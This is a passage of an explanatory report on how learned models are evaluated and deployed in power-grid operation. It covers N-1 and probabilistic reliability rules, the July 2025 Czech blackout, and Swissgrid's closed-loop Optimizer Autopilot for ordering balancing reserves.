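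The underlying working paper, which has not been formally peer reviewed, is more modest. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025) adapts a model from game theory. Generating companies and load aggregators (firms that manage the consumption of many customers) each choose how much power to produce or use. A shared score adds up the benefits of consumption, then subtracts the cost of generation and a large penalty if generation and consumption don't match. The model cannot represent an overloaded line or a cascade.

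At each step, one randomly chosen player may change its amount. It picks option a with a probability proportional to

exp(T × payoff of a)

so it usually picks a good option but occasionally a bad one. If T is 1 and one of two options is worth 5 more than the other, the player picks the worse one about once in 150 times.

In the main experiment by Tapia and colleagues, "AI-enabled" players could choose any permitted amount, while the others could choose only amounts close to their current one. None of the players was a trained model. The team ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps for each level of adoption. With three AI-enabled players of each type, the score rose quickly and stayed fairly stable. With six or more of each, an increasing number of runs dropped to a much lower score. An AI-enabled player could make one very bad move that the others, limited to small changes, could not make up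 for.

The researchers also gave AI-enabled players faster decisions, more reliable communications or a better chance of picking the best option, but none of these advantages caused such a decline.

Even the one decline is weak evidence about AI, because the players called AI-enabled are the original game's ordinary players, who could all choose from the full range. The new element is the limit on everyone else, so raising the number of AI users mostly restores the original game. When the researchers tried to reproduce that game, many runs fell to the same low score, though they could not fully replicate the published results.

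Tapia and colleagues recommend human oversight and limits on the range of actions open to AI. The model gives some support for the limits, since small changes are easier for other players to correct. But the limits can be too strict. When every player could make only small changes, the runs were stable but settled at a lower score than runs with one or three AI-enabled players of each type.

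## Reliability rules: from N-1 to probabilistic criteria

How much evidence a learned model needs depends on the reliability rule it must meet. Manoharan's random audit, for example, limits the share of unsafe outages, but N-1 allows none. European law now also requires system operators to develop a method that considers how likely each outage is and how much harm it would do.

### How operators apply N-1

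An N-1 study starts from the grid's present flows and voltages. As *Real-Time Stochastic Assessment of Dynamic N-1 Grid Contingencies* (2025) describes it, software removes a single line, generator or transformer, recalculates the flows and voltages, and flags any limit they would break. It repeats this for each element. If an outage would break a limit, operators re-dispatch generators or change the network's connections.

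Planners begin these studies long before the day of operation. The Czech system operator, ČEPS, checks its maintenance plans against N-1 in annual, monthly, weekly and daily studies. In real time, North American operators repeat the calculation every few minutes, according to *Enhanced Energy Management System with Corrective Transmission Switching Strategy. Part I* (2018). They also hold generation in reserve, but that alone doesn't guarantee N-1, because the line needed to deliver it may already be full.

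Operators can satisfy the rule in two ways. With preventive control, they keep flows low enough beforehand that the outage breaks no limit. With corrective control, they accept a temporary overload after the outage, which the equipment can tolerate until an operator or an automatic scheme removes it. Corrective control is usually cheaper, but the grid depends on the correction working.

N-1 needs only a grid model and a list of outages. Nobody has to estimate a probability, and two engineers with the same inputs should get the same result. The rule has lasted partly because it is "easy to understand and thus easier to trust", according to the *Biennial Progress Report on Operational Probabilistic Coordinated Security Assessment and Risk Management* (2023) from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators. Operators have also assumed, usually correctly, that two elements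 will rarely fail at once.

GARPUR's *Current practices, drivers and barriers for new reliability standards*, a survey of nine European operators, found that they mainly followed N-1 but in different ways. Under the European definition, a single "contingency" can also include several elements, so an operator can put a likely pair of outages on its contingency list.

### A secure grid that lost 2,300 megawatts

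On the morning of 4 July 2025, the Czech grid counted as N-1 secure. The ICS Investigation Expert Panel's *Grid Incident in Czech Republic on 4 July 2025* (2025) gives calculations showing that if the 400-kilovolt line V411 tripped, a smaller line, V208, would reach 98.2 per cent of its limit. A few minutes earlier, calculations had also shown a transformer reaching 114.5 per cent. ČEPS accepted this because the transformer could carry 120 per cent for up to three hours and operators had a corrective action ready.

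At 11:51 a conductor on V411 broke and the line tripped. Thirty-eight seconds later, a generating unit at the Ledvice power plant began to lose output, because a defective relay in a valve's motor had left the valve stuck. Smaller plants in the area lost output too. V208 was at 126 per cent of its limit by 11:52 and later reached 143 per cent. Just before noon an operator switched it off. Within about three seconds, relays opened the two remaining connections, leaving the area about 1,800 megawatts short of generation.

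The area collapsed in less than a second, too fast for under-frequency load shedding to save it. About 2,300 megawatts of demand, 28 per cent of the Czech total, lost supply. oEnergetice.cz's *International experts confirm ČEPS analysis* reports that around one million customers were affected.

N-1 covers the loss of either the line or the generating unit, but not both within a minute. ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) attributes the overloads to an unexpected loss of generation after an N-1 event. The two failures may have been connected. Within five seconds of the line trip, Ledvice and another plant detected a change in frequency and switched to a different control mode. The switch may have required the valve with the defective relay to operate. If so, the chance of losing the unit was much higher just after the line trip than at other times.

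The result of the N-1 study also gave little warning, because a line passes whether it would reach 50 per cent of its limit or 98.2 per cent.

The blackout in Spain and Portugal ten weeks earlier is even harder to represent as a list of single outages. ENTSO-E (2026) attributes it to many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and generator disconnections.

### Expected loss in one hour

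Suppose an operator is considering two possible events in the coming hour:

| Event | Probability | Energy customers would lose | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lines fail together | 0.002 | 400 MWh | 0.8 MWh |
| One transformer fails | 0.00001 | 1,000 MWh | 0.01 MWh |

The expected loss, which is the probability multiplied by the energy lost, is 80 times larger for the joint outage than for the transformer failure. Yet N-1 requires protection only against the transformer failure, unless the operator has listed the two lines as one contingency. If each megawatt-hour of lost supply costs customers €10,000, the expected cost is €8,000 for the joint outage and €100 for the transformer failure. Spending €2,000 would therefore be worthwhile to prevent the joint outage but not the transformer failure.

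A joint probability of 0.002 is far too high for two unrelated lines in ordinary weather. If each fails once a year on average, the chance that both fail in a given hour is about 1 in 77 million. But lines can share a cause of failure. *Probabilistic Wind-Induced Failure Assessment of Double-Circuit Transmission Lines in High-Voltage Power Systems* (Di Giacinto, 2024) studies circuits on the same towers, which a single storm can disable together. Because N-1 covers only single failures, it leaves out the most risk in bad weather.

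Expected loss gives the same weight to one blackout of 1,000,000 MWh as to a thousand outages of 1,000 MWh each, even though a national blackout probably does more harm per megawatt-hour, because hospitals, water supply and communications may fail together.

### A limit on severe outcomes

Karangelos, Panciatici and Wehenkel (2016), in *Whither probabilistic security management for real-time operation of power systems?*, deal with this by combining two objectives. The first is a limit on severe outcomes:

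probability (loss greater than the severe level) ≤ ε

Here ε is a small risk that somebody has decided to accept. Among the strategies that meet this limit, the operator chooses the one with the lowest total of operating cost and expected cost to customers.

Their calculation also includes the chance that corrective control fails, which makes it relevant to learned models. For each outage, it considers every way the grid might respond and multiplies the two probabilities:

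expected loss = Σ (probability of outage) × Σ (probability of response) × (loss)

Take the earlier pair of 500-megawatt lines carrying 900 megawatts together. A controller cuts 400 megawatts of generation if either line trips. Suppose the chance of a trip in the next hour is 0.0001, the controller fails with probability q, and a failure causes a blackout that costs 5,000 MWh. Then

expected loss = 0.0001 × q × 5,000 = 0.5q MWh

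At €10,000 per megawatt-hour, this is €5,000 × q. The alternative is to hold the flow to 500 megawatts and replace the other 400 with generation that costs, say, €10 more per megawatt-hour, which adds €4,000 an hour. On expected cost alone, the controller would be worth using even if it failed 79 per cent of the time.

The limit on severe outcomes is much stricter. If ε is one in a million, 0.0001 × q must not exceed 0.000001, so q can be at most 1 per cent. In a storm that raises the chance of a trip to 0.001, the limit on q falls to 0.1 per cent. A controller with a failure rate of 0.5 per cent could act in calm weather, but in the storm the operator would have to reduce the flow beforehand.

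### GARPUR's trial on the French grid

The European Commission co-funded GARPUR, a research project that developed criteria of this kind from 2013 to 2017. Four system operators tested its methods, and GARPUR calls the results very promising. One test, by the French operator RTE, compared four rules on a model of the grid in south-eastern France:

- N-0, which protects only the intact grid
- strictly preventive N-1
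- a probabilistic rule covering single outages
- a probabilistic rule that also covered some double outages

GARPUR's *Results from pilot testing using the quantification platform prototype* (2017) describes the procedure. The software first made day-ahead decisions under each rule, using grid data from 2013. It then sampled about 100 possible departures from the forecast and made further preventive decisions for each. Finally, it simulated outages and corrective actions, allowing for the chance that those actions would fail.

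Strictly preventive N-1 cost more than the probabilistic rule for single outages and was only very slightly more reliable. Adding double outages could raise the cost again with little benefit. When the researchers assumed higher failure rates, the probabilistic rule resembled strict N-1. This suggests that N-1 is a reasonable approximation in difficult conditions but is expensive when conditions are easy.

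The trial only weakly supports changing the rule, though. The software used the linear DC equations, so it could not show voltage problems, and it ignored fast dynamics. It treated any failed corrective action as a blackout, an assumption GARPUR considers too strong. The results depended strongly on the assumed probability of such a failure, which is the hardest number to establish for a learned controller. The tested rules also left out the project's own reliability target, so they had no equivalent of ε.

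### The 2027 deadline

Article 44 of the European rules on coordinated security analysis requires all transmission system operators to jointly develop a common method for probabilistic risk assessment and propose it by 31 December 2027. National regulators had rejected the operators' first draft of the rules, partly because it contained too little detail on this subject, according to the EU's agency for energy regulators, ACER (2019).

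That date is a deadline for the proposal. Regulators must still approve it, and the article sets no date for using the method in control rooms. ENTSO-E intends the method to complement N-1, not replace it.

Some operators already calculate the probabilities such a method needs, most notably Statnett in Norway and Landsnet in Iceland. Statnett's method, VAFFEL, has four steps:

1. Calculate the average yearly failure rate of all overhead lines at each voltage.
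2. Adjust the rate for each line according to its own record. If the average is 0.2 failures a year and a line has had 4 in 10 years, its adjusted rate lies between 0.2 and 0.4.
3. Use past weather at each tower to estimate how the chance of failure rises with, for example, wind speed.
4. Apply the weather forecast to each segment of the line and combine the results. Ten segments with a probability of 0.001 each give the line a probability of about 0.01 for that hour.

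VAFFEL ignores wind direction and covers only overhead lines. In 2023 ENTSO-E planned to test it for use across Europe. By December 2025, ENTSO-E (2025) reported progress in testing the probability calculations, collecting data and assessing the impact of outages.

To assess impact, ENTSO-E proposes simulating the outage, then the automatic actions that follow, and then the loss of any element still over its limit. The simulation repeats these steps until the grid settles or a cascade begins. A cascade would receive a very high or infinite cost. If the cost were infinite, even a one-in-a-billion chance of a cascade would be an unacceptable risk, so the method would ignore probability for the worst events, as N-1 does.

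Continental Europe has already approved a probabilistic rule for a narrower purpose, setting how much power plants must hold in reserve for their first automatic response to a change in frequency. Regulators approved the rule in January 2025 and completed national approvals that October, according to ENTSO-E's *System Operation European Stakeholder Committee* (2025), and operators were implementing it in December. Sizing this reserve is easier than setting limits on every line because the whole interconnection shares the reserve.

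### Why adoption has been slow

Researchers have proposed probabilistic criteria since the 1970s, but Karangelos and colleagues wrote in 2016 that neither operators nor regulators had accepted any of them. The reasons they give are poor data, heavy computation, difficulty in showing the social benefit, and disputes over who should pay. For example, if a cheaper dispatch in one country raises the risk of an outage in a neighboring country, the two operators have to agree on how to divide the saving and the cost.

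The outage data have large gaps. Of the 21 operators that answered ENTSO-E's 2023 survey, only about 43 per cent recorded the weather at the time of an outage. ENTSO-E found that operators had recorded the cause of too many faults as unknown, and that data for lines between 100 and 150 kilovolts were sparse.

Even good records accumulate slowly for a single line. By the 3/n rule, showing that its outage probability is below 0.00001 an hour would take 300,000 hours without an outage, or 34 years. A thousand lines together would accumulate that many hours in under two weeks, but their average could hide a few weak lines. VAFFEL's second step is a compromise between the line's own record and this average.

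Control-room practice is another obstacle. ENTSO-E reports that operators would need training to interpret the results, and that some companies hesitate because their local rules are deterministic. New tools are designed with this in mind. *Real-Time Dynamic N-1 Screening* (2026) estimates the probability that a short circuit will lead to severe overloads elsewhere, but uses it only internally, to rank outages for detailed simulation. Operators would see risk categories, not the probabilities.

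Nobody has agreed on an acceptable level of risk either. ENTSO-E hopes that the first calculations will show how much risk operators already accept under N-1, which could serve as a starting point. GARPUR's *Transition roadmap* projected gradual adoption over the following decades.

### Would statistical evidence about learned models count?

This suggests that probabilistic rules would help learned models, because such rules require a controller's failure rate, which N-1 does not use. Developers could then submit test results as formal evidence, and a regulator could compare them with a stated requirement.

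This is correct for corrective controls. In the two-line example, a controller meets the limit in calm weather if its q is at most 1 per cent. By the 3/n rule, about 300 trials without a failure would support that figure. Those trials would have no formal use under N-1 alone.

But q has to be the chance of failure when a line has just tripped under heavy load, not the average over all conditions. In their general formula, Karangelos and colleagues let this probability depend on the state of the grid, the outage and the chosen action. A learned model is most likely to fail in unusual states, so 300 trials from ordinary days would not establish q.

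Shared errors matter here too. If ten sites each have a controller that fails 1 per cent of the time, multiplying the ten failure rates makes it look practically impossible for all ten to fail at once. But if they all run the same model, the chance of that could be as high as 1 per cent.

For dispatch, learned models gain less from a change of rule, because N-1 is already a clear test. Software can check each proposed dispatch against every listed outage, however the model arrived at it. Statistical screening saves little work under a rule this strict. When Manoharan tightened the allowance for unsafe outages to 1 per cent, the method had to check every outage on the two smaller grids and still had to do 76 per cent of the work on the largest.

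A learned model can also help calculate how reliable the grid is. *Chance-Constrained Outage Scheduling using a Machine Learning Proxy* (2018) uses one to help schedule maintenance. It defines reliability as the share of single outages that the grid survives, so a grid that survives 199 out of 200 scores 0.995, while N-1 requires a score of 1. If such a model overestimated reliability, planners could approve an unsafe schedule that appeared to meet the criterion, so the model's errors would need the same scrutiny as a controller's.

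### Would the pass-or-fail test disappear?

One could also draw the opposite conclusion, that probabilistic rules would remove the test that made automation auditable. An auditor can repeat an N-1 calculation and find that a line would reach 103 per cent of its limit, but would find it much harder to show that an operator's estimate of a 0.0001 chance of an outage was wrong.

This objection fails in its simple form. A probabilistic rule still gives a pass or a fail, because the chance of a severe outcome is either below ε or not, and an auditor who has the inputs can repeat the calculation. The European plan also keeps N-1. N-1 results depend on judgement too. For example, the Czech study accepted a transformer loaded to 114.5 per cent because of a planned correction.

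The objection is stronger when it concerns the inputs. An outage doesn't show that a forecast probability of 0.001 was wrong. An auditor could collect all the hours with a forecast near 0.001 and check whether about one in a thousand had an outage. That would test the forecasting method, but regulators and courts usually have to assess a particular decision after a blackout.

Companies would also have a reason to argue for low probabilities. In the two-line example, reducing the estimate of q from 2 per cent to 1 per cent would save €4,000 for each hour of heavy flow. A developer could claim that a failed trial was unrepresentative and should not count. As with a type test, regulators could limit this by fixing the test cases and the rules for excluding them in advance.

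Learned models could gain some authority without any change to N-1. If there are firm limits on what a controller can do, the operator could list its worst possible action as a contingency and check that the grid would survive it, without estimating a failure rate. But this check would cover only a wrong action on an otherwise healthy grid. N-1 doesn't cover joint failures, such as the controller failing just after the line outage it was meant to correct.

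## Learned models that already act in system operators' control rooms

In spring 2025 the Swiss system operator, Swissgrid, gave the Optimizer Autopilot, a program built around a learned model, authority to act on the national grid in closed loop. The program orders balancing energy, the extra or reduced generation that a system operator buys at short notice to correct an imbalance. Swissgrid's *ML & Optimization Engineer* (2026), a job advertisement, claims that no other European transmission operator had run such a system before.

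### Manual and automatic reserves

Swissgrid's *Balancing Roadmap Switzerland* describes three layers of reserves. Primary reserves at power plants across continental Europe respond to a change in frequency within seconds. Swissgrid's software then sends a new signal every second to plants providing the secondary, or automatic, reserve, which can reach full output in five minutes. This secondary control is the European counterpart of automatic generation control.

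Swissgrid orders the tertiary, or manual, reserve in 15-minute blocks. Plants get at least 2.5 minutes' notice and take ten minutes to reach the ordered output. Before the Autopilot, an operator decided on each order, which is why the reserve is called "manual".

The automatic reserve covers whatever imbalance remains, so the only decision is how much manual reserve to order beforehand. Manual reserve is usually cheaper, and ordering it early keeps the automatic reserve free for emergencies. *Forecasting Intra-Hour Imbalances in Electric Power Systems* (2019) describes the same practice at Statnett in Norway, where operators lacked an effective tool for forecasting the imbalance.

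Suppose an operator expects a shortage of 300 megawatts for the next quarter of an hour. With illustrative prices of €100 per megawatt-hour for manual reserve and €250 for automatic reserve, the two options cost

manual: 300 × 0.25 × 100 = €7,500

automatic: 300 × 0.25 × 250 = €18,750

If the operator orders 300 megawatts of manual reserve and the shortage is only 200, the automatic reserve has to cancel the other 100. Swissgrid calls this a counter-activation. At €50 per megawatt-hour, it adds €1,250, for a total of €8,750. The total would have been €5,000 with a perfect forecast and €12,500 with the automatic reserve alone. An imperfect forecast can therefore save money even if it causes more counter-activations.

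### The learned part and the optimisation

In a talk included in Swissgrid's *BGM Partner Meeting 2025* (2025), Jennifer Abou-Najm and Jacob Tran divide the Autopilot into two steps. A machine-learning model forecasts the imbalance, and an ordinary economic optimisation then chooses the cheapest mix of reserves to cover it. According to the June slides in Loser's *Active Balancing Meeting* (2026), the model forecasts up to 120 minutes ahead, and the optimisation accounts for grid stability and risk as well as price.

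The learned model only forecasts the imbalance in megawatts, and conventional optimisation code turns that forecast into an order. Unlike projection, which enforces known limits, the optimisation cannot correct a bad forecast, because it has no independent measurement of the future imbalance. If the model forecasts a shortage when a surplus is coming, the optimisation will choose the cheapest way to cover the shortage, which will make the surplus larger.

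### From decision support to autopilot

Swissgrid introduced the program in stages:

1. In November 2023 a team began a proof of concept.
2. In May 2024 the Optimizer entered the control room as an advisory tool.
3. In January 2025 the team began to design an automatic version.
4. In April or May 2025 that version went live. Swissgrid's own documents differ on the month.

According to Steiner's article for Swissgrid, *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, the idea came from several master's theses. Control-room staff were sceptical. They had been activating this energy for decades and asked why a machine should suddenly do it better. They hardly used the advisory tool, partly because it took so much time, so Swissgrid brought in interns to help raise its usage. Later, the teams agreed in a joint meeting to simply try it. The project manager for technology recalls that their shared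 goal was to get the usage rate as high as possible.

*Secondary control activation analysed and predicted with explainable AI* (2021) had described complex models' opacity as an obstacle to using them in power system control. In Steiner's account, though, the staff's objections were about their own experience and the extra work.

The extra work is practical evidence that advice repeated every few minutes can overload operators, as Zhang, Sun and colleagues argue. It also made the advisory stage less useful as a test. A high usage rate shows that people followed the recommendations, not that the recommendations were good, and an intern whose job is to raise that rate is a weak check on the program.

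Swissgrid can test the forecast whether or not anyone follows it, by comparing it with the actual imbalance after each of the year's roughly 35,000 quarter-hours. A relay may go years without a fault to respond to. But there are far fewer chances to test the forecast on large imbalances. In Swissgrid's data from January 2024 to June 2025, the largest 1 per cent exceeded roughly 500 to 630 megawatts, depending on the day of the week. *Probabilistic forecasting of power system imbalance using neural network-based ensembles* (2024) gives a similar figure for Belgium, where imbalances exceed 500 megawatts 1.3 per cent of the time. The largest 1 per cent amounts to about 350 quarter-hours a year, many of them on the same few days, so they provide far fewer than 350 independent tests.

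### What operators still do

According to Swissgrid's project page, *Optimizer Autopilot*, the program activates balancing energy fully automatically while the operator keeps an overview of the grid. Steiner adds that operators regularly check and categorise the results. The operators no longer approve each order, so they are supervisors in the sense used earlier.

By November 2025, Swissgrid's Optimizer performed 96 per cent of balancing energy activations, in normal service and for the whole country, which makes it a closed-loop deployment. The company does not always describe it that way. Swissgrid's *Annual Report 2025* says that the program makes recommendations, which would make it advisory, and the project page calls its practical use a pilot application.

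Operators presumably handled the other 4 per cent, but Swissgrid doesn't explain in its public descriptions which cases these were. The 96 per cent figure is reassuring if operators took over at random, but if they took over whenever conditions became difficult, the Autopilot's record is little evidence of how it performs in those conditions.

### Error rates and savings

Swissgrid reports that the average error of the imbalance forecast fell from 81 megawatts when operators made it to 51 when the Autopilot did. The average imbalance from January 2024 to June 2025 was about 127 megawatts, so always forecasting zero would have given an average error of about that size. By this rough comparison, the operators' forecasts cut the error by a third and the Autopilot's by 60 per cent.

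This is good evidence that the forecast works on ordinary days, but an average is much weaker evidence about the worst days. A model could be wrong by 40 megawatts in 99 per cent of quarter-hours and by 1,140 megawatts in the rest, and still have an average error of 51 megawatts.

In line with the earlier example, use of the cheaper manual and replacement reserves rose by 26 per cent, while use of automatic reserve fell by 28 per cent. (Replacement reserves were a slower product that Swissgrid stopped using at the end of 2025.) Counter-activations rose by about 10 per cent. Abou-Najm and Tran describe this as a riskier path that is economically optimal.

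They put the projected annual cost at €198 million with the Autopilot and €256 million with the operators, a saving of 23 per cent. The annual report gives savings of tens of millions of francs, which is consistent with this. But several other things were also reducing costs:

- Energy suppliers had improved their solar forecasts, and the *Balancing Roadmap* gives this as one reason why extreme activations became less frequent in 2025.
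- Swissgrid (2026) reports that sellers of balancing energy were applying a price cap recommended by the Swiss regulator, ElCom.
- In January 2026 a new price system for imbalances took effect. Balancing costs in the following months were up to 75 per cent lower than a year earlier.

Swissgrid (2026) also says procurement costs fell from CHF 684.5 million in 2024 to CHF 462.6 million in 2025, and credits most of the drop to the Autopilot and better procurement. Those costs include the energy lost in the lines, so the drop can't be used to estimate what the Autopilot saved. A better estimate would come from running the operators' old method in shadow mode, recording what it would have ordered in the same quarter-hours without placing those orders.

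### A change in the market

The new price system also severely tested the learned model. Under the old system, a company whose customers or power plants deviated from its schedule paid a penalty even if the deviation helped balance the national grid. The new system rewards helpful deviations, and trading companies are now allowed to deliberately hold an unbalanced position of up to 50 megawatts.

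These companies respond to the same imbalance that the Autopilot is meant to correct. Suppose the country is 100 megawatts short. The Autopilot orders 100 megawatts, the companies add 60, and the country has a surplus of 60. Each response is reasonable by itself. The two automatic schemes in the 2011 blackout around San Diego interacted in a similar way, although the usual result in Switzerland is a higher bill.

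Abou-Najm and Tran warned of this two months before the change. Their model needed two years of historical data, and no such data existed for the new market. They considered a model trained only on recent data, but expected it to do better in the few situations where companies reacted and worse everywhere else. They proposed running both models and training a third, a meta-learner, to combine the two forecasts.

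By June 2026 the team had added automatic selection of the most accurate model, a model that could specialise in particular data, and an optimisation that took more account of risk. The new optimisation was meant to prevent orders that the automatic reserve would then have to cancel on a large scale.

The imbalance had become harder to predict. It changed sign 23.5 times a day, up from 19.7, and its autocorrelation fell from 0.85 to 0.72. Autocorrelation measures how closely each value resembles an earlier one. For the simplest possible forecast, which uses only that earlier value, the share of the variation left unexplained is

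1 − (autocorrelation)²

This rises from 28 to 48 per cent, but the imbalances had become smaller. According to Loser's figures, traders reduced them by 22 per cent in January and 37 per cent in April. The largest imbalance in the first four months was 595 megawatts, compared with 838 in 2025 and 1,400 in 2024. The forecast error in megawatts may therefore not have grown, but the June slides don't include a new figure for it.

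This was a distribution shift with a known date, and Swissgrid had months to prepare for it. Operators of a controller that responds to faults would rarely get such a warning.

### The Autopilot and the four criteria

| Criterion | Does the Autopilot meet it? |
|---|---|
| Deterministic | Partly. Engineers could probably repeat a decision if they had recorded the inputs and the model version, but automatic selection can change which model is in use |
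| Derived from physics | Mostly no. The need to balance supply and demand is physical; the forecast comes from past data and the choice of reserve from prices |
| Narrow in scope | Mostly. It orders reserves from a list of offers, but traders react to the same imbalance |
| Exhaustively studied | No. The evidence is historical data, a year as an advisory tool and results in service |

Swissgrid gave the program authority even though it matched the four criteria poorly, which counts against the criteria. Automatic generation control, an older control that does a closely related job, also matched them poorly.

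The Swiss approach to changes differs even more from the formal review that American remedial action schemes need when their logic changes. According to the job advertisement for the Autopilot's engineers, the work is fast and done in short cycles, and applicants should enjoy rapid prototyping but also know that the final details must be "rock solid". This process makes sense only if a mistake in a new version is easy to correct.

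### Bounded, reversible and backed up

For an ordinary mistake by the Autopilot, that condition holds. Individual offers of manual reserve have been between 5 and 100 megawatts, and each order covers a quarter of an hour. Continental Europe keeps 3,450 megawatts of primary reserve, which is fully active when frequency is 0.2 hertz from normal. If primary reserve alone had to cover a mistaken order of 100 megawatts, frequency would change by

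0.2 × 100 ÷ 3,450 ≈ 0.006 hertz

The money would be lost, but the Swiss automatic reserve would rebalance the grid within minutes, and the Autopilot could order a different amount for the next quarter-hour.

Swissgrid's public descriptions mention monitoring and alarms, but not a cap on how much the program may order in total or a rule for when it must hand control back to an operator. The size of an offer limits a single order, but not the sum of several. A hard cap on the total would be easy to write in ordinary code and would let an outsider calculate the program's worst possible action.

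The automatic reserve can also run out. Suppose it has 400 megawatts available in each direction and the country is 250 short. If the Autopilot mistakenly forecasts a surplus and orders plants to cut 200 megawatts, the shortage grows to 450, and the last 50 have to come from neighbouring countries. Forecasts are most likely to be badly wrong on unusual days, which are also the days when the automatic reserve is already in use. Loser's slides give a practical example in which the automatic reserve was fully activated and traders' positions had made a bad situation worse. Swissgrid wants data on those positions so that the reserve stays available for real emergencies.

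It is harder to establish whether Swissgrid admitted the program because its actions are bounded, reversible and backed up. Its stated reasons are instead lower costs, less work for operators and a decision too complex for people to optimise in real time. Still, it is hard to imagine the teams agreeing simply to try a program whose first serious mistake could have caused a blackout. Most plausibly, Swissgrid wanted to lower costs, and the older reserves made it acceptable to act on evidence that would be far too weak for a relay.

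The case proves little, because the Autopilot decides what to buy while older automation keeps the grid stable. It still matters because people had made these decisions for decades, the orders change the output of real power plants, and Swissgrid let the program take over without proving anything about its learned part.

### Other learned tools

| Tool | What it does | Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer Autopilot, Switzerland | Forecasts the imbalance and orders reserves | Closed loop |
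| GridOptions, Netherlands | Recommends ways to relieve overloaded lines | Advisory |
| Neural network for residual arcs, in line protection | Detects whether the arc on an opened phase has gone out | Closed loop, if it controls re-energising directly |
| Optimiser for distance-relay settings | Searches for good settings before installation | Advisory |

In his thesis, *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, Koster (2025) studied operators at TenneT, the Dutch system operator, which uses GridOptions. He describes GridOptions as one of the first AI-based decision-support tools deployed in system operators' control rooms. It gives operators context and recommendations, but communication is one-way. Koster explores closer cooperation between operators and AI, with people still in control of safety-critical decisions.

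PSRC Working Group C43 lists both the arc detector and the settings optimiser as existing applications. The optimiser uses a search method modelled on evolution, and the group includes an example from a 115-kilovolt line. An engineer can check the optimiser's proposed settings before anyone installs them.

The arc detector is more like the Swiss case than it first appears. It acts only after a conventional relay has cleared the fault. If the detector wrongly reports that the arc has gone out, the line is re-energised too early and the relay can trip it again. If it misses the end of the arc, the phase may stay open longer than necessary. Either error does some harm, but the older protection still limits the harm.

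### Switching lines and shedding load

An action is usefully reversible only if someone or something can notice the mistake and correct it before the harm occurs. A wrong order for reserves leaves minutes to do this, but wrongly switching a line may leave almost no time. In the Czech blackout of July 2025, the operator who switched off an overloaded line had about three seconds to reverse the decision before relays cut off the area.

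This is a good reason to keep GridOptions advisory when it recommends new connections inside substations, but it doesn't rule out giving such a tool more authority. Operators often plan switching before a line is overloaded, which leaves time for conventional software to run a full N-1 study on the proposed layout. The tool could then be allowed to act only on layouts that pass. Its authority would depend on this prior check, since being able to undo the action afterwards would help little.

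Load shedding is a worse fit. Customers lose power the moment the breakers open, and reconnecting them later does not undo an interrupted operation or a stopped production line. Failing to shed load when needed can black out the whole area. The Swiss program also has two layers of automatic reserves and an operator behind it, whereas the grid sheds load after its reserves have failed.

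## Automatic algorithms at the edge of the grid

Swissgrid decided to let a program order its reserves, but hardly anyone made such a decision for the grid edge, meaning the distribution network and the customer devices connected to it. Solar inverters, batteries, thermostats, car chargers and data-centre power supplies change how much power customers draw or export without approval from a control room. On 22 July 2026, data centres in Virginia cut their draw from the grid by about 3,800 megawatts in this way, within two minutes of a line fault.

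### Who sets the behaviour

These are common arrangements, though contracts and national rules differ:

| Algorithm | Who sets its behaviour | Learned model? | Can the system operator see or overrule it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household solar inverter | A technical standard, the local utility and the manufacturer | No, a fixed curve | Rarely sees single devices; some countries require remote control |
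| Trading software for large batteries | The battery's owner or a trading company | Often, to forecast prices | Sees bids and output, and can usually instruct the battery in an emergency, but does not see the software |
| Aggregated home batteries | The company that runs the fleet | Often, to forecast prices and household demand | Sees the fleet's total if the company sells services to the grid |
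| Smart thermostat | The manufacturer or an energy company; the household can override it | Sometimes | Usually only through a programme the household has joined |
| Electric-car charging | The driver, the car maker or a charging company | Sometimes; often only a timer | Usually not |
| Data-centre power supply | The equipment manufacturer and the site's owner | Not in the cases described below | Usually not |

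When an algorithm at the edge of the grid uses a learned model, the model usually makes a forecast, as in the Swiss Autopilot, and ordinary code turns the forecast into a schedule. The controls that respond to voltage and frequency mostly follow fixed rules.

### A fixed curve for voltage

Solar power flowing back from houses can raise the voltage on a distribution line. An inverter can counteract this by shifting the timing of its current relative to the voltage, which makes it absorb reactive power and lowers the voltage nearby (Narang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2021, *An Overview of Issues Related to IEEE Std 1547-2018 Requirements*).

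IEEE 1547-2018, the American standard for connecting small generators, includes a curve for this response. With the default settings for Category B, the more demanding of its two performance categories, the inverter does nothing between 0.98 and 1.02 times nominal voltage. Above 1.02, absorption rises in a straight line and reaches 44 per cent of the inverter's rating at 1.08:

absorption = 44% × (voltage − 1.02) ÷ (1.08 − 1.02)

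At 1.05 times nominal this gives 44% × 0.03 ÷ 0.06 = 22 per cent. On a 120-volt supply that is 126 volts, the top of the normal range. An inverter rated at 10 kilovolt-amperes, a limit on its real and reactive power together, would absorb 2.2 kilovolt-amperes of reactive power. It could still deliver

√(10² − 2.2²) ≈ 9.8 kilowatts

of real power, so on most days the household would lose little or nothing. If voltage climbs beyond 1.06, a second curve that GridLab, a technical adviser on grid policy, recommends as a backstop starts to cut real power too.

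An engineer can read the response at any voltage from the curve and confirm it with a few tests. Physics doesn't determine all the settings. PPL Electric, a Pennsylvania utility, calculates each inverter's curve from its size, location and local voltage history, according to the utility's *Volt/VAR Curve & Ride-Through Settings Guidelines*. GridLab prefers the standard Category B curve for most devices, partly because uniform settings cause less confusion. With uniform settings, thousands of inverters start to respond at the same voltage, but this is mostly harmless because the response starts at zero and grows gradually.

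### Software that follows a price

A program that schedules batteries has no such curve. Suppose a home battery stores 10 kilowatt-hours and can charge or discharge at 5 kilowatts. The program forecasts a price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour at night and 30 cents in the evening, so it charges the battery for two hours at night and sells the energy in the evening, for a gain of up to $2 before energy losses. If the forecast is wrong, the household loses some money, but the battery stays within its ratings. However, nobody can use a measurement at the house to work out when the battery will charge, because that depends on the forecast, which may change when the company retrains its model.

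One battery hardly matters to the grid, so the risk lies in what a fleet does together. Take 10,000 of these batteries, each equally likely to be charging or idle at a given moment. On average they draw 25 megawatts. The standard deviation, which measures how far the total typically strays from that average, is

2.5 kW × √(n × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

where n is the number of batteries and ρ is the correlation between any two of them. If they decide independently, ρ is 0 and the total typically strays by only 0.25 megawatts. A correlation of 0.01, too small to notice by watching a few houses, raises this to 2.5 megawatts. If all of them follow the same forecast in the same way, ρ is 1 and the figure is 25 megawatts, because the whole fleet is either charging or idle.

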